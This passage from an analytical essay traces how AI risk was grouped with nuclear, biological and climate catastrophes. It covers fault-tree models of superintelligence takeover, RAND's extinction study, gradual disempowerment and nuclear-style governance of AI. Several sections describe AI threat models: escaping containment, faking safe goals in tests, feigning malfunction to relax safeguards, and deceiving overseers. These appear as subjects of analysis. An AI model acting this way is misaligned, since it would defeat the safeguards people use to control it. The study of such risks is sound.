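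Under the procedure, MacArthur's departure should have raised the value of nuclear work, because each remaining dollar was now a larger share of the field's funding. Longview Philanthropy, which advises donors interested in the long-term future, opened a fund for nuclear weapons policy. But a donor who accepted the 2022 tournament's extinction figures would still have had a reason to prefer AI.

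## What kind of disaster the list led people to expect

The 2022 forecasting tournament's definition of a catastrophe had a five-year limit, which excluded any slow decline in which people lost their incomes, then their influence and finally any say over their future. The limit suits most of the hazards on the list and matches how researchers had long studied them, as separate events with separate causes.

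### One cause, one chain

Beard and Torres call this method *etiological*, from the medical term for the study of causes. Researchers sort catastrophes by their primary cause, trace the steps from the trigger to the disaster, and look for a preventable step. For example, nuclear war could lead to nuclear winter and then famine, and governments could break that chain at the beginning by avoiding war or near the end by storing food. According to Beard and Torres, the scientists who warned about such dangers often opposed measures like civil defence and famine relief, because they doubted that these would work and feared that preparing for a disaster would weaken the effort to prevent it.

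Bostrom and Ćirković's 2008 book puts its chapter on AI under unintended consequences, with climate change and natural plagues, and puts nuclear war and engineered disease under hostile acts. The book therefore presents AI mainly as a source of accidents. A terrorist's use of AI to design a virus would belong under hostile acts, although preventing either kind of disaster might require testing the same AI system.

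Later surveys kept the format. *The Era of Global Risk*, a 2023 introduction to the field, has separate chapters on natural, ecological, biological and AI risks, though it also has a chapter on how military AI could contribute to other catastrophes. A 2025 review, *Extinction of the human species*, discusses possible causes of extinction and how likely experts think each one is.

Sorting risks by cause makes a huge subject manageable, since a volcanologist and a virologist can each see which part is theirs. But Beard and Torres point out that it works only if a few pathways lead to the disaster and researchers can model them simply enough to find a remedy. Asteroids meet this condition well. An astronomer can calculate an asteroid's orbit, and planning to deflect the asteroid does not change that orbit.

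### A fault tree for superintelligence

Tony Barrett and Seth Baum, the founders of GCRI, applied the method to AI in unusual detail. In 2013, they and a colleague analysed how the United States and Russia might start a nuclear war by mistake. They used a fault tree, a diagram that engineers also use to work out how a nuclear power plant could fail. Barrett and Baum (2016) then drew a fault tree for AI in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*.

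A fault tree has the disaster at the top and its possible causes below. An AND gate means that all the events beneath it must happen, and an OR gate means that any one of them is enough. The disaster at the top of this tree is a catastrophe caused by a superintelligence with a "decisive strategic advantage", Bostrom's term for enough superiority to dominate the world completely. Six conditions must all hold:

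- It is possible for an AI to become superintelligent by repeatedly improving itself.
- Somebody builds a "seed AI" that can start this process.
- Containment fails, and the AI gains a decisive strategic advantage.
- People fail to give it safe goals.
- It does not develop safe goals by itself.
- Nothing deters it from acting on unsafe ones.

Preventing any one of the six would prevent the disaster, so Barrett and Baum attach possible interventions to the branches. Review boards could stop a dangerous project or require containment, much as American health officials review risky biomedical research. Developers could restrict an AI to answering questions, or use other AI systems to police it. The choice depends on how fast the AI improves. In a "hard takeoff" it improves too quickly for people to intervene, so its goals must be safe before anyone switches it on. A "soft takeoff" would leave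 trainers time to correct it as it improves.

Barrett and Baum assigned no probabilities, but if each of the six conditions had a 90% chance of holding once the ones before it held, the chance of disaster would be 0.9⁶, or about 53%. Containment that failed 45% of the time instead of 90% would halve this to about 27%.

The calculation is reliable only if the analyst knows how the failures are related. Engineers can put a power plant's backup generators in separate buildings so that one flood does not disable them all. An AI clever enough to escape containment might also be clever enough to fake safe goals during testing, in which case the two safeguards would tend to fail together. Barrett and Baum note, following Bostrom, that an AI, unlike a faulty pump, might even pretend to malfunction so that its keepers would suspend the containment. They still conclude that the analysis is "not fundamentally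 different" from that of other technological catastrophes. This is fair for the branches about research projects and coding errors, but it underrates the difficulty of the branches where the AI itself might be working against the safeguards.

They also assume, though they call the assumption contestable, that humanity losing control of its destiny is not in itself a catastrophe. In their model, an all-powerful AI that treated people well would count as a success. Under Bostrom's definition of existential risk, it could be a failure if it permanently prevented people from deciding what to do with their future.

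*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, finds that analyses of catastrophic AI risk are still hard to use directly to choose safeguards or set limits on acceptable risk.

### How AI differs from the rest of the list

The table compares AI with three other hazards on features that affect how well a single chain of causes can describe them.

| | Pathogen | Nuclear weapon | Warming climate | AI system |
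|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does it pursue goals? | No | No, but its owners do | No | Some systems do |
| Does it react to countermeasures? | It evolves, without foresight | No, but rival states do | No | It may plan around them |
| Who makes it? | Nature or a laboratory | Nine governments | Almost everyone who burns fuel | A few leading companies and many smaller developers |
| What good does it do? | Little, though research on it helps medicine | Possibly deterrence | Little, though the fuels that cause it power economies | A great deal, in many kinds of work |
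| How visible is it? | Hidden until people fall ill or take tests | Tests and large factories are hard to hide | Scientists measure it continuously | Its output is visible, but its goals are hard to check |
| How fast does the harm come? | Weeks to years | Minutes, then years of famine | Decades to centuries | Disputed: days to decades |

Ord observed that nuclear weapons came from a sudden breakthrough and belong to a few powerful actors, whereas climate change continues a centuries-long trend to which everyone contributes. AI has something in common with both, since a few companies build the most capable systems, but much of their effect depends on millions of separate decisions about how to use them.

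The single-cause method works least well for threats that pursue goals and react to countermeasures. Bacteria become resistant to a drug because the resistant ones survive, and doctors can study how quickly this happens. A goal-directed AI, however, might recognise a safeguard before meeting it in practice and behave well until it found a way around it. Its good behaviour in tests would then be poor evidence that the safeguard worked.

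### Yudkowsky's argument that AI is different in kind

The best-known early argument that AI differs in kind from other hazards is Yudkowsky's chapter in the book that grouped them together, *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008). The chapter had circulated as a draft two years earlier. In it, Yudkowsky (2006) calls AI the hardest of the book's risks to discuss, because neither past statistics nor well-tested physical models can put a limit on its probability. He thinks this makes an AI catastrophe more worrying.

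Yudkowsky mainly argued that people underestimate intelligence because they associate it with clever professors, and so may think it no match for a gun or a fortune. But guns and money are products of human intelligence, and mice have neither. An AI as far beyond people as people are beyond mice might find ways to get what it wants that are on nobody's list. He therefore refused to class AI with ordinary progress in medicine or construction, writing that "sufficiently tall skyscrapers don't potentially start doing their own engineering."

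Yudkowsky also warned against predicting an AI's behaviour by imagining oneself in its place. Old science fiction magazines sometimes showed a giant insect from space carrying off a woman in a torn dress, as if the insect would find her attractive because the illustrator did. An AI's goals might be as different from human goals as such an insect's would be. Engineers can say that a bridge will hold thirty tons because they choose a design they understand. Yudkowsky feared that AI researchers would instead keep adding algorithms that worked, without understanding the whole system, and trust that the result would be friendly.

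If he is right, an analyst can describe the beginning and end of a takeover but not the middle, because a much more capable mind would choose the steps. The safest time to intervene would then be before anyone builds the system. This argument is strongest for an AI far beyond human ability, since experts in computer security or biology might still anticipate most of what a somewhat superhuman system could do. It is also a weak guide to policy, because people can't judge how worried to be about methods that nobody can imagine.

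### RAND's three routes to extinction

In 2025 RAND, an American research organisation known for its Cold War work on nuclear strategy, studied how AI could cause human extinction. The lead author, Michael Vermeer, explains the study in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. He and his colleagues, an engineer and a mathematician, started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, then tried to find one. They counted only the death of every human being as extinction, and asked whether an AI could cause it through nuclear war, disease or climate change, not whether it would try to.

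The team found no plausible way for AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons. Even if AI launched all of the world's 12,000-plus warheads, the fires would produce less ash than the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs, and the fallout could not cover all usable farmland.

A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough for humanity to recover. A combination of engineered pathogens could probably kill nearly everyone it infected, but an AI using them would still have to reach communities that had cut themselves off. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the RAND report as unable to show that this was a likely extinction risk or to rule it out.

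Carbon dioxide alone would not make the whole Earth uninhabitable, but industry can make far more powerful greenhouse gases. A few hundred megatons of these would be enough, which is less than the mass of plastic people produce each year. The RAND team considered this kind of climate change a real extinction threat and a possible refutation of its hypothesis, although it was unclear what AI would contribute.

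On every route, the AI would need four things: the aim of causing extinction, control of key physical systems, the ability to persuade people to help and to hide what it was doing, and the ability to keep running after the people maintaining it had died. Vermeer concludes that extinction by these routes could not happen by accident. But he thinks someone might plausibly create an AI with all four, perhaps unintentionally, and notes that developers have already observed AI that can scheme and deceive.

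The three routes are also hazards on the list, so the team was in effect asking whether AI could cause a nuclear war, a pandemic or a climate disaster bad enough to kill everyone. Specialists understand these disasters well enough to count warheads and tonnes of gas, which makes the study more precise than Yudkowsky's argument. But the study omits anything an AI might do that is not already a familiar catastrophe. The Existential Risk Observatory made this objection in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, adding that the study had tried to predict the plans of something much smarter than the researchers.

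The Observatory's more damaging criticism is that those who seize power seldom kill all their subjects. In 1940, the German bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 people, roughly 0.01% of the Netherlands' nine million inhabitants, and the country surrendered. An AI that gained control of humanity in a similar way could cause extinction later, by any method and at any speed. The comparison leaves out the German army, which had already invaded and could have bombed other cities, and an AI would need some comparable source of power. But it still shows how much the study's definition excludes. Permanent loss of control with everyone still alive would be an existential catastrophe, but in RAND's analysis it would count as a failed attempt at extinction.

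The requirement that an AI aim at extinction also fits only part of the older theory. It would cover Bostrom's calculator-building machine if the machine killed people because doing so helped it build calculators, but not if their deaths were a side effect.

In a separate exercise on loss of control, RAND asked participants to advise the American president during a cyberattack. A week into the game, they learned that the attackers were uncontrolled AI agents spreading through the world's digital infrastructure, with no known motive. The agents threatened economies and armies without first causing a nuclear war, a pandemic or climate change.

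### Starting from weaknesses

Researchers in the third wave offered alternatives to starting with a disaster's trigger. In 2018 Shahar Avin and colleagues at CSER proposed asking which critical system fails, how the failure spreads around the world, and why nobody prevents or contains it. The critical systems include a survivable temperature and the food supply. Failures can spread through winds that carry volcanic dust, or through things that copy themselves, such as viruses and malware.

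Malware that disabled power grids might come from criminals, a hostile government or an AI that had escaped its developers. The list would put these three cases under different headings, but Avin's questions would have similar answers for each. In all three, it would help if engineers could restart the grid by hand.

In the same year, the legal scholars Hin-Yan Liu, Kristian Lauta and Matthijs Maas borrowed the distinction between hazard, vulnerability and exposure from disaster research. Beard and Torres illustrate it with a supervolcano, where the eruption is the hazard, the failure of agriculture is the vulnerability, and the loss of sunlight is the exposure that connects them. Liu and colleagues add that a small shock can destroy a society that is already fragile. They warn that preventing a pandemic or a nuclear war would achieve little if social strife or the collapse of ecosystems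 wiped out humanity decades later.

Karin Kuhlemann, a lawyer and philosopher, argues that the field has preferred "sexy" risks, which arrive suddenly, involve impressive technology and fit neatly into one academic discipline. Her "unsexy" risks, such as soil erosion and mass unemployment, build up slowly, and no single discipline covers them. She classes AI as a sexy risk, but mass unemployment caused by AI would be an unsexy one.

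Looking for vulnerabilities is useful when nobody knows which shock will come next, but it offers less protection against an opponent that chooses where to attack. Stronger power grids would make any attack harder, but a capable AI could target the banks or the water supply instead.

### Decisive and accumulative risk

Ord describes an existential catastrophe as "a single decisive event rather than any combination of events". Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, calls the corresponding view of AI the *decisive* hypothesis, in which a superintelligent system abruptly causes human extinction or irreversible decline. She contrasts it with an *accumulative* hypothesis, in which many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until a shock it could once have survived causes permanent collapse.

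She compares the process to climate change, in which each emission seems minor, and draws on research into financial crises and failing power grids. A small disturbance spreads through connected systems and grows as one failure causes others, until the whole system passes a tipping point. Comparing AI with climate change, another hazard on the list, therefore also supports the gradual view.

In 2025 Jan Kulveit, David Duvenaud and colleagues described a related danger they called *gradual disempowerment*. They argued that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they need people. Companies need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI could replace people in most of these roles, institutions would have less reason to serve them. A company that adopted AI to keep up with its competitors might be acting sensibly, but if all companies did so,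 people could permanently lose their influence without any AI seizing it.

Kasirzadeh's account ends in collapse, while gradual disempowerment might happen during an economic boom. Someone watching for blackouts and famine could miss it entirely.

### A gradual catastrophe in a single-cause model

Kasirzadeh illustrates the accumulative hypothesis with a scenario set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and too few new ones have appeared. Fabricated news and images have made reasonable public debate almost impossible. Criminals use AI and hijacked household devices to attack power grids. Governments watch their citizens more closely, citizens resist, and governments respond with more surveillance.

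Suppose one of these attacks blacks out several continents and civilisation never recovers. The single-cause method starts with the primary cause, which here would probably be a cyberattack. AI would appear only as a criminal's tool. The entry for loss of control would be empty, because all this could happen without anyone losing control of an AI.

The next part is the chain from trigger to disaster, in which an attack causes a blackout, then shortages of food and water, then collapse. People recovered from earlier blackouts but not from this one because millions have no savings and nobody believes official instructions any longer. The chain omits both conditions, though an analyst could add them to a fault tree under an AND gate. But a standard fault tree runs in one direction, from causes to disaster, and cannot show surveillance causing resistance that leads to more surveillance. The analyst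 would have to add this loop by hand, one round at a time, or leave it out.

The last step of the method is to find a link to break, and the obvious choice is to protect the grid. That might well prevent this blackout, but society would remain just as fragile, and a drought or a banking crisis could have the same effect the following year. Most of Barrett and Baum's interventions, such as confining a superintelligence or giving it safe goals, would be irrelevant because the scenario contains no superintelligence. The analysis omits the years of decisions by employers, advertisers and police forces that made a blackout fatal.

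The accumulative hypothesis also has gaps. Kasirzadeh leaves open how to set the critical thresholds, so it is hard to tell whether a country is approaching one or going through a temporary crisis. Societies have recovered from mass unemployment, propaganda and world wars, so anyone predicting an irreversible collapse has to explain why this time would be different.

Kulveit and colleagues give a better answer to that question, which is that strikes, elections and revolts work largely because rulers depend on the people taking part. A government whose factories, tax revenue and army no longer depended on human labour could ignore all three. This explanation holds only if AI replaces people almost everywhere, including in the police and the army. If it replaced only office workers, everyone else would still have considerable power to reverse the change.

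### Cremer and Kemp's criticism

Definitions of catastrophe differ on whether they include a world where people live comfortably but have lost all influence. In 2021 Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp criticised the field for building contested values into its central term. To say that an event would destroy humanity's potential, a researcher must decide what that potential is, and the field's founders took their answer largely from transhumanism and utilitarianism. Cremer and Kemp wanted to separate how likely extinction is from how bad it would be. They also objected to speculative probabilities and recommended the methods of disaster research, which examine vulnerability, exposure and response as well as hazards.

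People still use the terms differently. In AI circles, *p(doom)* means a person's estimate of the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports that some people mean extinction by "doom", while others also include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society. Two researchers who both say 10% may therefore be estimating the chance of different outcomes.

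Defenders of the field reply that a concern about extinction does not depend on the founders' philosophy. Beard and Torres think that every mainstream ethical theory would condemn causing human extinction, even if most would not give it the overriding importance that utilitarians do. Defenders also argue that the broad definition is useful. A field that studied only extinction and collapse would have no reason to investigate gradual disempowerment, since everyone might survive it in comfort. Calling disempowerment a catastrophe requires a judgement about what makes a human future worth having, and researchers can state that judgement openly.

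The criticism of methods also applies to some parts of the field more than others. Avin, Liu and their colleagues had published their alternatives three years earlier, and Kemp worked at CSER. Studying a whole system has its own drawback, because an analyst can always add another connection and may end up with a diagram in which everything affects everything else. The case for Cremer and Kemp's approach is strongest where many people contribute to the harm, as in Kasirzadeh's scenario, and weaker where a single capable AI could cause the disaster, since stopping that AI would then matter most.

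### Where the idea of a sudden takeover came from

The expectation that AI would take over suddenly came mostly from Good's older idea of an intelligence explosion, more than from the list. Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues begin *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* with this idea and present the Singularity Institute's aim as reducing the risk of a catastrophe from such an explosion. Burden and colleagues quote an early "default scenario" in which Yudkowsky expected the first self-improving AI to have, at least potentially, "nearly absolute physical power over our world".

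The expectation of a sudden disaster comes from the idea that an AI could improve itself. Suppose each improvement leads on average to 0.9 further improvements. One improvement then leads to an average total of ten, counting the first, before the process dies out. At 0.99 the total is a hundred, and at 1 or above it grows without limit until something else, such as a shortage of computer chips, stops the process. A small advance in the AI's ability could therefore turn slow progress into explosive progress.

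Yudkowsky compared the way an AI might improve to a nuclear reactor. AI Impacts' *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* explains that the comparison concerns a pile of uranium, not the power of atomic bombs. Little happens as workers add material until the pile reaches a critical mass, and the reaction then proceeds much faster than the workers did. Yudkowsky could make this comparison without thinking of AI as a weapon or putting it on a list with nuclear war.

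People who accepted the list still disagreed about whether AI would take over suddenly. In late 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and Yudkowsky debated online how quickly an AI could improve itself. Hanson expected a more gradual change spread across many organisations. He had contributed a chapter on social collapse to the same 2008 book as Yudkowsky, so studying global catastrophes did not commit anyone to expecting an intelligence explosion.

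The list also covered slow disasters. It usually included climate change, and Bostrom's "whimper" was gradual by definition. But the list added habits to the older theory that made sudden disasters easier to study: giving each cause its own heading, setting a deadline for counting deaths, and emphasizing a decisive event, as Ord did. These habits probably delayed work on gradual AI risk, though they cannot be the only reason. Kasirzadeh points out that early theorists pictured AI as a single agent acting on its environment, which would have drawn attention to takeover in any case.

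The list more clearly influenced ideas about how an AI, or a person using one, might kill very many people. RAND examined nuclear weapons, pathogens and the climate because people already regarded them as existential threats. Good's argument gives no reason to choose any of the three. Nuclear and biological weapons later appeared in legal definitions of dangerous AI.

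## Nuclear controls as a model: inspection, supply limits and plant safety

Researchers who grouped AI with nuclear weapons could borrow policies as well as scenarios. Since 1945 governments have debated international ownership of nuclear technology and have tried inspections, export bans and reactor licences, leaving a long record of what worked and what failed. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that use this record to give advice about AI.

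To find them, Hatz searched two academic databases, a preprint server and the web for English-language articles and reports. A work qualified if it was mainly about AI risk or governance, examined a nuclear case or theory, and made recommendations. Hatz excluded works that discussed the comparison only in general terms or that argued for extending existing law to military uses of AI.

The 43 works address four problems: how societies first deal with a powerful new technology, how rival states can avoid disaster, what international institutions and agreements AI needs, and how a country should regulate safety at home. Several came from the multi-hazard centres. While at FHI, Ord studied the years before the first atomic bomb test, and the sample also includes Baum's comparison of AI with other global risks. The grouping's influence is easy to document in this case, though researchers at Harvard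 and RAND also drew on nuclear history.

Hatz argues that much of the value of comparing AI with nuclear technology doesn't depend on how similar they are, in response to critics who often object that the two are too different for the comparison to help. Nuclear history provides concepts for describing rivalry, including the theory of deterrence. Learning that a nuclear policy would fail for AI is also useful as a warning. And the history makes bold proposals respectable, because serious people once asked governments to give up the most powerful weapon in the world.

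These uses set a lower standard than an inspection system has to meet, because a bold proposal can widen a debate even if it never works. Hatz's selection also favours the comparison, since a writer who thought nuclear history irrelevant would seldom have studied a nuclear case closely enough to be included. Copying a nuclear policy for AI depends on whether AI meets the condition that made the policy possible, and the answer differs between international control, supply limits and plant safety rules.

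### The Baruch Plan

The boldest nuclear proposal was to take the technology away from individual countries. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) traces the idea to the physicist Niels Bohr, who warned Winston Churchill in May 1944 and Franklin Roosevelt that August of the danger of an arms race. In early 1946, consultants led by J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the Los Alamos laboratory, gave an American government committee a detailed plan under which an international authority would control the world's uranium and carry out every dangerous nuclear activity itself.

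Inspection is simpler if only the authority may enrich uranium, because any national enrichment plant is then a violation, whatever its stated purpose. Enrichment raises the share of the type of uranium that sustains a chain reaction, and it can produce fuel for a power station or material for a bomb. If countries may enrich uranium for peaceful purposes, inspectors therefore have to work out what each plant is for.

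The financier Bernard Baruch presented a modified version to the United Nations in June 1946. He added a rule that no country could use its veto to escape punishment for a violation. The Soviet Union replied within days with its own plan, which would have banned and destroyed atomic weapons first. The order mattered because, under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have admitted inspectors while the United States still had its bombs, in return for what *You Need to Know About the Baruch Plan*, an essay on the online forum LessWrong, calls "a pinky promise" to give them up later.

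The talks had failed by the end of the year, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949. Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined", meaning it had more than enough causes. The two governments expected different things from an agreement, their interests conflicted around the world, and trust had been declining since early 1945. By the middle of 1946, American officials had given up any hope they had in the plan. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work Hatz summarises, conclude from this that rivals will not see an agreement as fair if it preserves one country's lead.

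This failure may be only a partial guide to AI. Zaidi and Dafoe think that radical proposals are taken seriously when a technology is spectacularly disruptive and world politics is in crisis. Both conditions held in 1945, when people had just seen what the bomb did to Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Governments may have to make decisions about AI before any such demonstration. Private companies also lead AI development, whereas states controlled nuclear technology in its first decades. And more nuclear weapons add little once a country can be sure of retaliating after an attack, while nobody has identified a point at which more capable AI stops being worth having.

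Some of the differences make agreement on AI easier. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that the wartime allies knew less about each other than today's great powers do, and that their economic and political systems put them more directly at odds. They also warn that the episode is a single case, and that one large shock might have changed its outcome. The Baruch Plan is therefore only weak evidence that such negotiations can't succeed, though it is good evidence about how they go wrong.

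### An atomic agency for AI

President Eisenhower proposed a more modest international agency in his 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) opened in 1957. It promotes peaceful nuclear technology, and its inspectors check that countries without nuclear weapons are not moving material from civil plants into military programmes. It does not own uranium mines or run the world's reactors.

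The agency's task grew with the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, in which countries without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them. Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* describes how the United States and the Soviet Union worked together on the treaty because both feared that many more countries would get nuclear weapons. Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary, had thought eight more countries might have the bomb by 1973. Four of those he named, Sweden, Australia, Japan and Germany, have never built one. The treaty is only part of the explanation, since American military protection also gave some of them less reason to want a bomb.

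In May 2023 OpenAI's leaders proposed a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) for superintelligence, with power to inspect the most advanced projects and test whether they met safety standards. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, also supported an AI agency modelled on the IAEA. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has since cited the IAEA as an example for AI.

*The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* (Afina and Lewis, 2023) explains why nuclear inspections succeed. A bomb requires plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which have distinctive signatures that instruments can measure. Even tiny traces found during a routine visit can expose a secret programme. Afina and Lewis judge the International Atomic Energy Agency "extraordinarily successful" at this, apart from its failure to detect Iraq's programme in the late 1980s. The agency also detected North Korea's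 violations but could not stop the country from building a bomb, so detection is only useful if other governments are willing to act on it.

An AI model is a file, so it gives off nothing for an instrument to detect, and anyone who has it can copy it. Ian Stewart, a critic whom Hatz cites, objected in 2023 that AI is digital and hard to detect, and that private groups do much of the work on it. Afina and Lewis add that fear of nuclear war gave governments a reason to accept inspection, but they themselves saw "no hard scientific evidence" that AI posed an existential risk. This second objection is a weaker argument against preparing an agency, because governments could design one and agree in advance what evidence would bring it into operation.

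Better instruments would not solve another problem with the proposal, which is whom it would inspect. The IAEA mainly inspects countries that have promised not to build nuclear weapons. The inspectors OpenAI's leaders proposed would have to enter the companies and countries that are furthest ahead, which have the most to lose from revealing their methods. In this respect, an "IAEA for AI" would resemble the Baruch Plan more than the IAEA.

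A closer precedent for inspecting the leaders is the later arms control treaties, under which the United States and the Soviet Union checked each other's missiles. According to Hatz, Baker studied the record of nuclear verification in 2023 and concluded that the difficulties of verification for AI might be reduced to a level that nuclear inspectors have handled before, if inspectors checked hardware instead of software and governments developed the methods in advance.

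Baker's reply answers the point about files, because the most capable models come from very large groups of chips, which inspectors can count. But an inspector might establish that a data centre used 50,000 chips for three months without learning whether the result was a weather model or a system that could attack a power grid. Hickey's study of the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, also in Hatz's review, emphasises this problem. Inspectors could often tell permitted missiles from forbidden ones by size and shape, and verification of AI would work better if engineers made permitted and forbidden systems easier to tell apart.

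### Treating chips like uranium

Non-proliferation also works by limiting supply. Few countries can enrich uranium or separate plutonium, and those few can refuse customers. In 2024, Sastry and colleagues proposed applying the same reasoning to compute, the specialised chips and processing power needed to train and run large AI models. According to Hatz, they argue that chips give governments an opportunity for control that data and algorithms do not, because chips are physical objects from a concentrated supply chain.

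Horowitz and Kahn (2025) note in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* that the Taiwanese company TSMC dominates production of the most advanced chips. TSMC relies on machines from one Dutch company, ASML, and Nvidia dominates chip design. A few governments could therefore restrict most of the supply of these chips.

Sastry and colleagues acknowledge limits to the comparison. Chips are harder to find than uranium because they emit no radiation. After developers have used the chips to train a model, its weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, can spread separately from the hardware, and nuclear technology has no close equivalent to this. The table compares fissile material, which sustains a nuclear chain reaction, with both chips and weights.

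| | Fissile material | Advanced chips | Trained weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a substitute? | No bomb works without it | Older chips and better algorithms can partly replace them | Other developers may train a similar model |
| Who can withhold it? | The few states that produce it | A few companies and their governments | The developer, until it publishes or loses them |
| Can inspectors find it? | Yes, even small traces | Large data centres are visible, but loose chips are easy to hide | Hardly, since they are a file |
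| Can a recipient copy it? | No | Only by building a chip industry | Yes, at almost no cost |
| Does the amount needed change? | Little, since physics sets a minimum | It falls as training methods improve | Smaller models can reach abilities that once took large ones |

Better training methods are a serious problem for any fixed limit on chips. Suppose that training a dangerous model takes 100,000 chips for three months, and that a treaty allows developers without a licence to own 10,000. If better methods halve the computing power required each year, 10,000 chips will be enough to do the same after about three years and four months. Regulators could keep lowering the limit, but it would then cover more and more ordinary companies and universities. The Non-Proliferation Treaty does not have this problem, because no design lets a country build a bomb from a few grams of uranium.

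Horowitz and Kahn think the comparison fails in three ways. First, AI has uses throughout the economy, whereas nuclear power supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy, so restricting AI means giving up much more. Second, no input to AI is as easy to deny to others as enriched uranium. Smugglers have reportedly taken large numbers of advanced Nvidia chips into China despite export controls, and Chinese companies may in time make their own. Third, even a crude nuclear weapon transforms a country's position, but the strategic value of AI rises gradually with its performance, so even the second-best AI is useful to the country that has it.

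Horowitz and Kahn's second objection matters most for supply limits. They describe the nuclear regime as an export cartel, which works only while outsiders can't get the goods elsewhere. High prices and refusals give outsiders a reason to develop substitutes. Horowitz and Kahn accept that export controls can delay competitors, and they disagree with supporters of chip controls partly about whether the delay justifies the drawbacks. A delay of a few years would be a poor result for a policy meant to stop the spread of AI permanently, but it might be valuable to someone who thinks safety researchers need the time.

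Horowitz and Kahn themselves mention an exception to the third objection. A breakthrough in superintelligence, a concept they regard as ambiguous and unproven, might give its creator a lasting advantage. Having superintelligence or not would then be as decisive as having nuclear weapons or not. People who worry about loss of control are mainly concerned with superintelligence, so the objection carries less weight against a treaty on it than against general controls on AI.

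### Chips for Peace

Supply limits last longer if the countries subject to them get something in return. Eisenhower's speech offered other countries help with peaceful nuclear technology, and in 2024 Cullen O'Keefe adapted the idea in a proposal called "Chips for Peace". According to Hatz, member states would commit to regulating the most capable AI at home, sharing its benefits widely, and together withholding chips and other essential inputs from states that did not join.

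The bargain depends on members having something that outsiders want and can't easily get elsewhere. In 2026 the members could offer advanced chips and access to the leading models. Good free models would weaken the offer, because a government that could download one for its hospitals and tax offices would have less reason to accept foreign rules. Horowitz and Kahn similarly argue that states won't need large stocks of controlled chips if openly available models follow soon after the leading ones and are good enough for most business and military purposes.

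The nuclear version of the bargain also carried the risk that a recipient would use peaceful technology to make weapons. India made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Canada could protest but could not take the reactor back. AI companies have more control because they can let foreign customers use a model over the internet without giving them its weights, and can cut off access later. A member state that wanted secure access might find this arrangement unacceptable because it could lose that access.

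A club of advanced states could also deepen global inequality, Hatz notes, and critics have long made the same charge against the nuclear regime. The Non-Proliferation Treaty let five countries keep their weapons while the others gave up the right to acquire any. According to Boudreaux and colleagues, the treaty became possible only after the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to limit further spread. The United States and China would need a similar shared interest before they could run a chip club together. Without China, the club would be an alliance against its main competitor, and China would have a strong reason to build its own supply chain.

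### Showing that a plant is safe enough

The rules for nuclear power stations require less international trust. A company that wants to run a reactor must first persuade a regulator that the reactor is safe. Wasil, Clymer and colleagues proposed in 2024 that AI developers should meet a similar standard, which they call *affirmative safety*. As Hatz describes it, developers would have to show that their activities keep certain risks below limits set in advance. Because the burden of proof would fall on the developer, a regulator could stop a project without first finding a fault.

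American regulators use a benchmark of one accident with serious core damage per 10,000 years of a reactor's operation. They can't confirm such a low rate from operating records alone. A reactor with that rate would have a 5% chance of running for 30,000 years without an accident, so it would take about that many accident-free years to be 95% confident that the true rate was lower. All the world's power reactors together have run for only about 20,000 years, with several severe accidents. Engineers instead count how often pumps, valves and generators fail, and use fault trees to calculate how likely the failures are to combine.

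This method works only if parts fail often enough for engineers to measure their failure rates, and if engineers understand how one failure affects another. AI currently meets neither condition for loss of control, since a model that fakes good behaviour in tests makes the measured failure rates misleading and may defeat several safeguards at once. In November 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, warned of "significant limitations" in current safety methods. According to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), the institute found no reliable proof that these methods would work for more powerful systems.

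If that is right, regulators applying an affirmative safety rule would soon face a hard choice. They could refuse to license more powerful models until the science improved, which would amount to a ban of unknown length, or they could accept much weaker evidence than they would for a reactor, in which case the public might take the licence for a stronger guarantee than it was. Supporters of the rule can argue that ignorance about a dangerous technology is a reason to wait, while opponents can reply that waiting could also do harm, for example by holding up medical research. The nuclear precedent doesn't settle this disagreement, because reactor engineers usually had a way to produce the evidence.

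The rule fits narrower risks better. A developer can set a limit in advance, then test how much more a model helps a novice plan a cyberattack than a search engine does. Errors are still possible, but the regulator would at least have a measurement to judge.

Other parts of nuclear regulation need less precise knowledge. Ortega, in another of Hatz's 43 works, recommends that AI developers decide in advance which incidents they will report, as nuclear and aviation companies have learned to do. Several other works call for a single outside body with a clear duty to audit companies or respond to incidents. Trout examines nuclear liability law, which often makes the plant's operator responsible for damage regardless of fault, caps total liability, and requires insurance or a government guarantee. That system can compensate people after a serious accident, but it would be of little use after a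 catastrophe that also destroyed the insurers and courts.

Critics of nuclear analogies are closer to this policy than the titles of their papers suggest. Afina and Lewis recommend an agency like the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), with staged releases, audits and risk assessments, and Horowitz and Kahn also name the FDA as a model. A drug company must show that its product is safe and effective before selling it, so the burden of proof falls on the applicant, as it does with a reactor licence. Aviation regulators use similar rules. AI policymakers could therefore have reached this idea without comparing AI with any other global catastrophic risk, and the case for it depends much less on the grouping than the case for an atomic agency does.

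### Export controls on a model, June 2026

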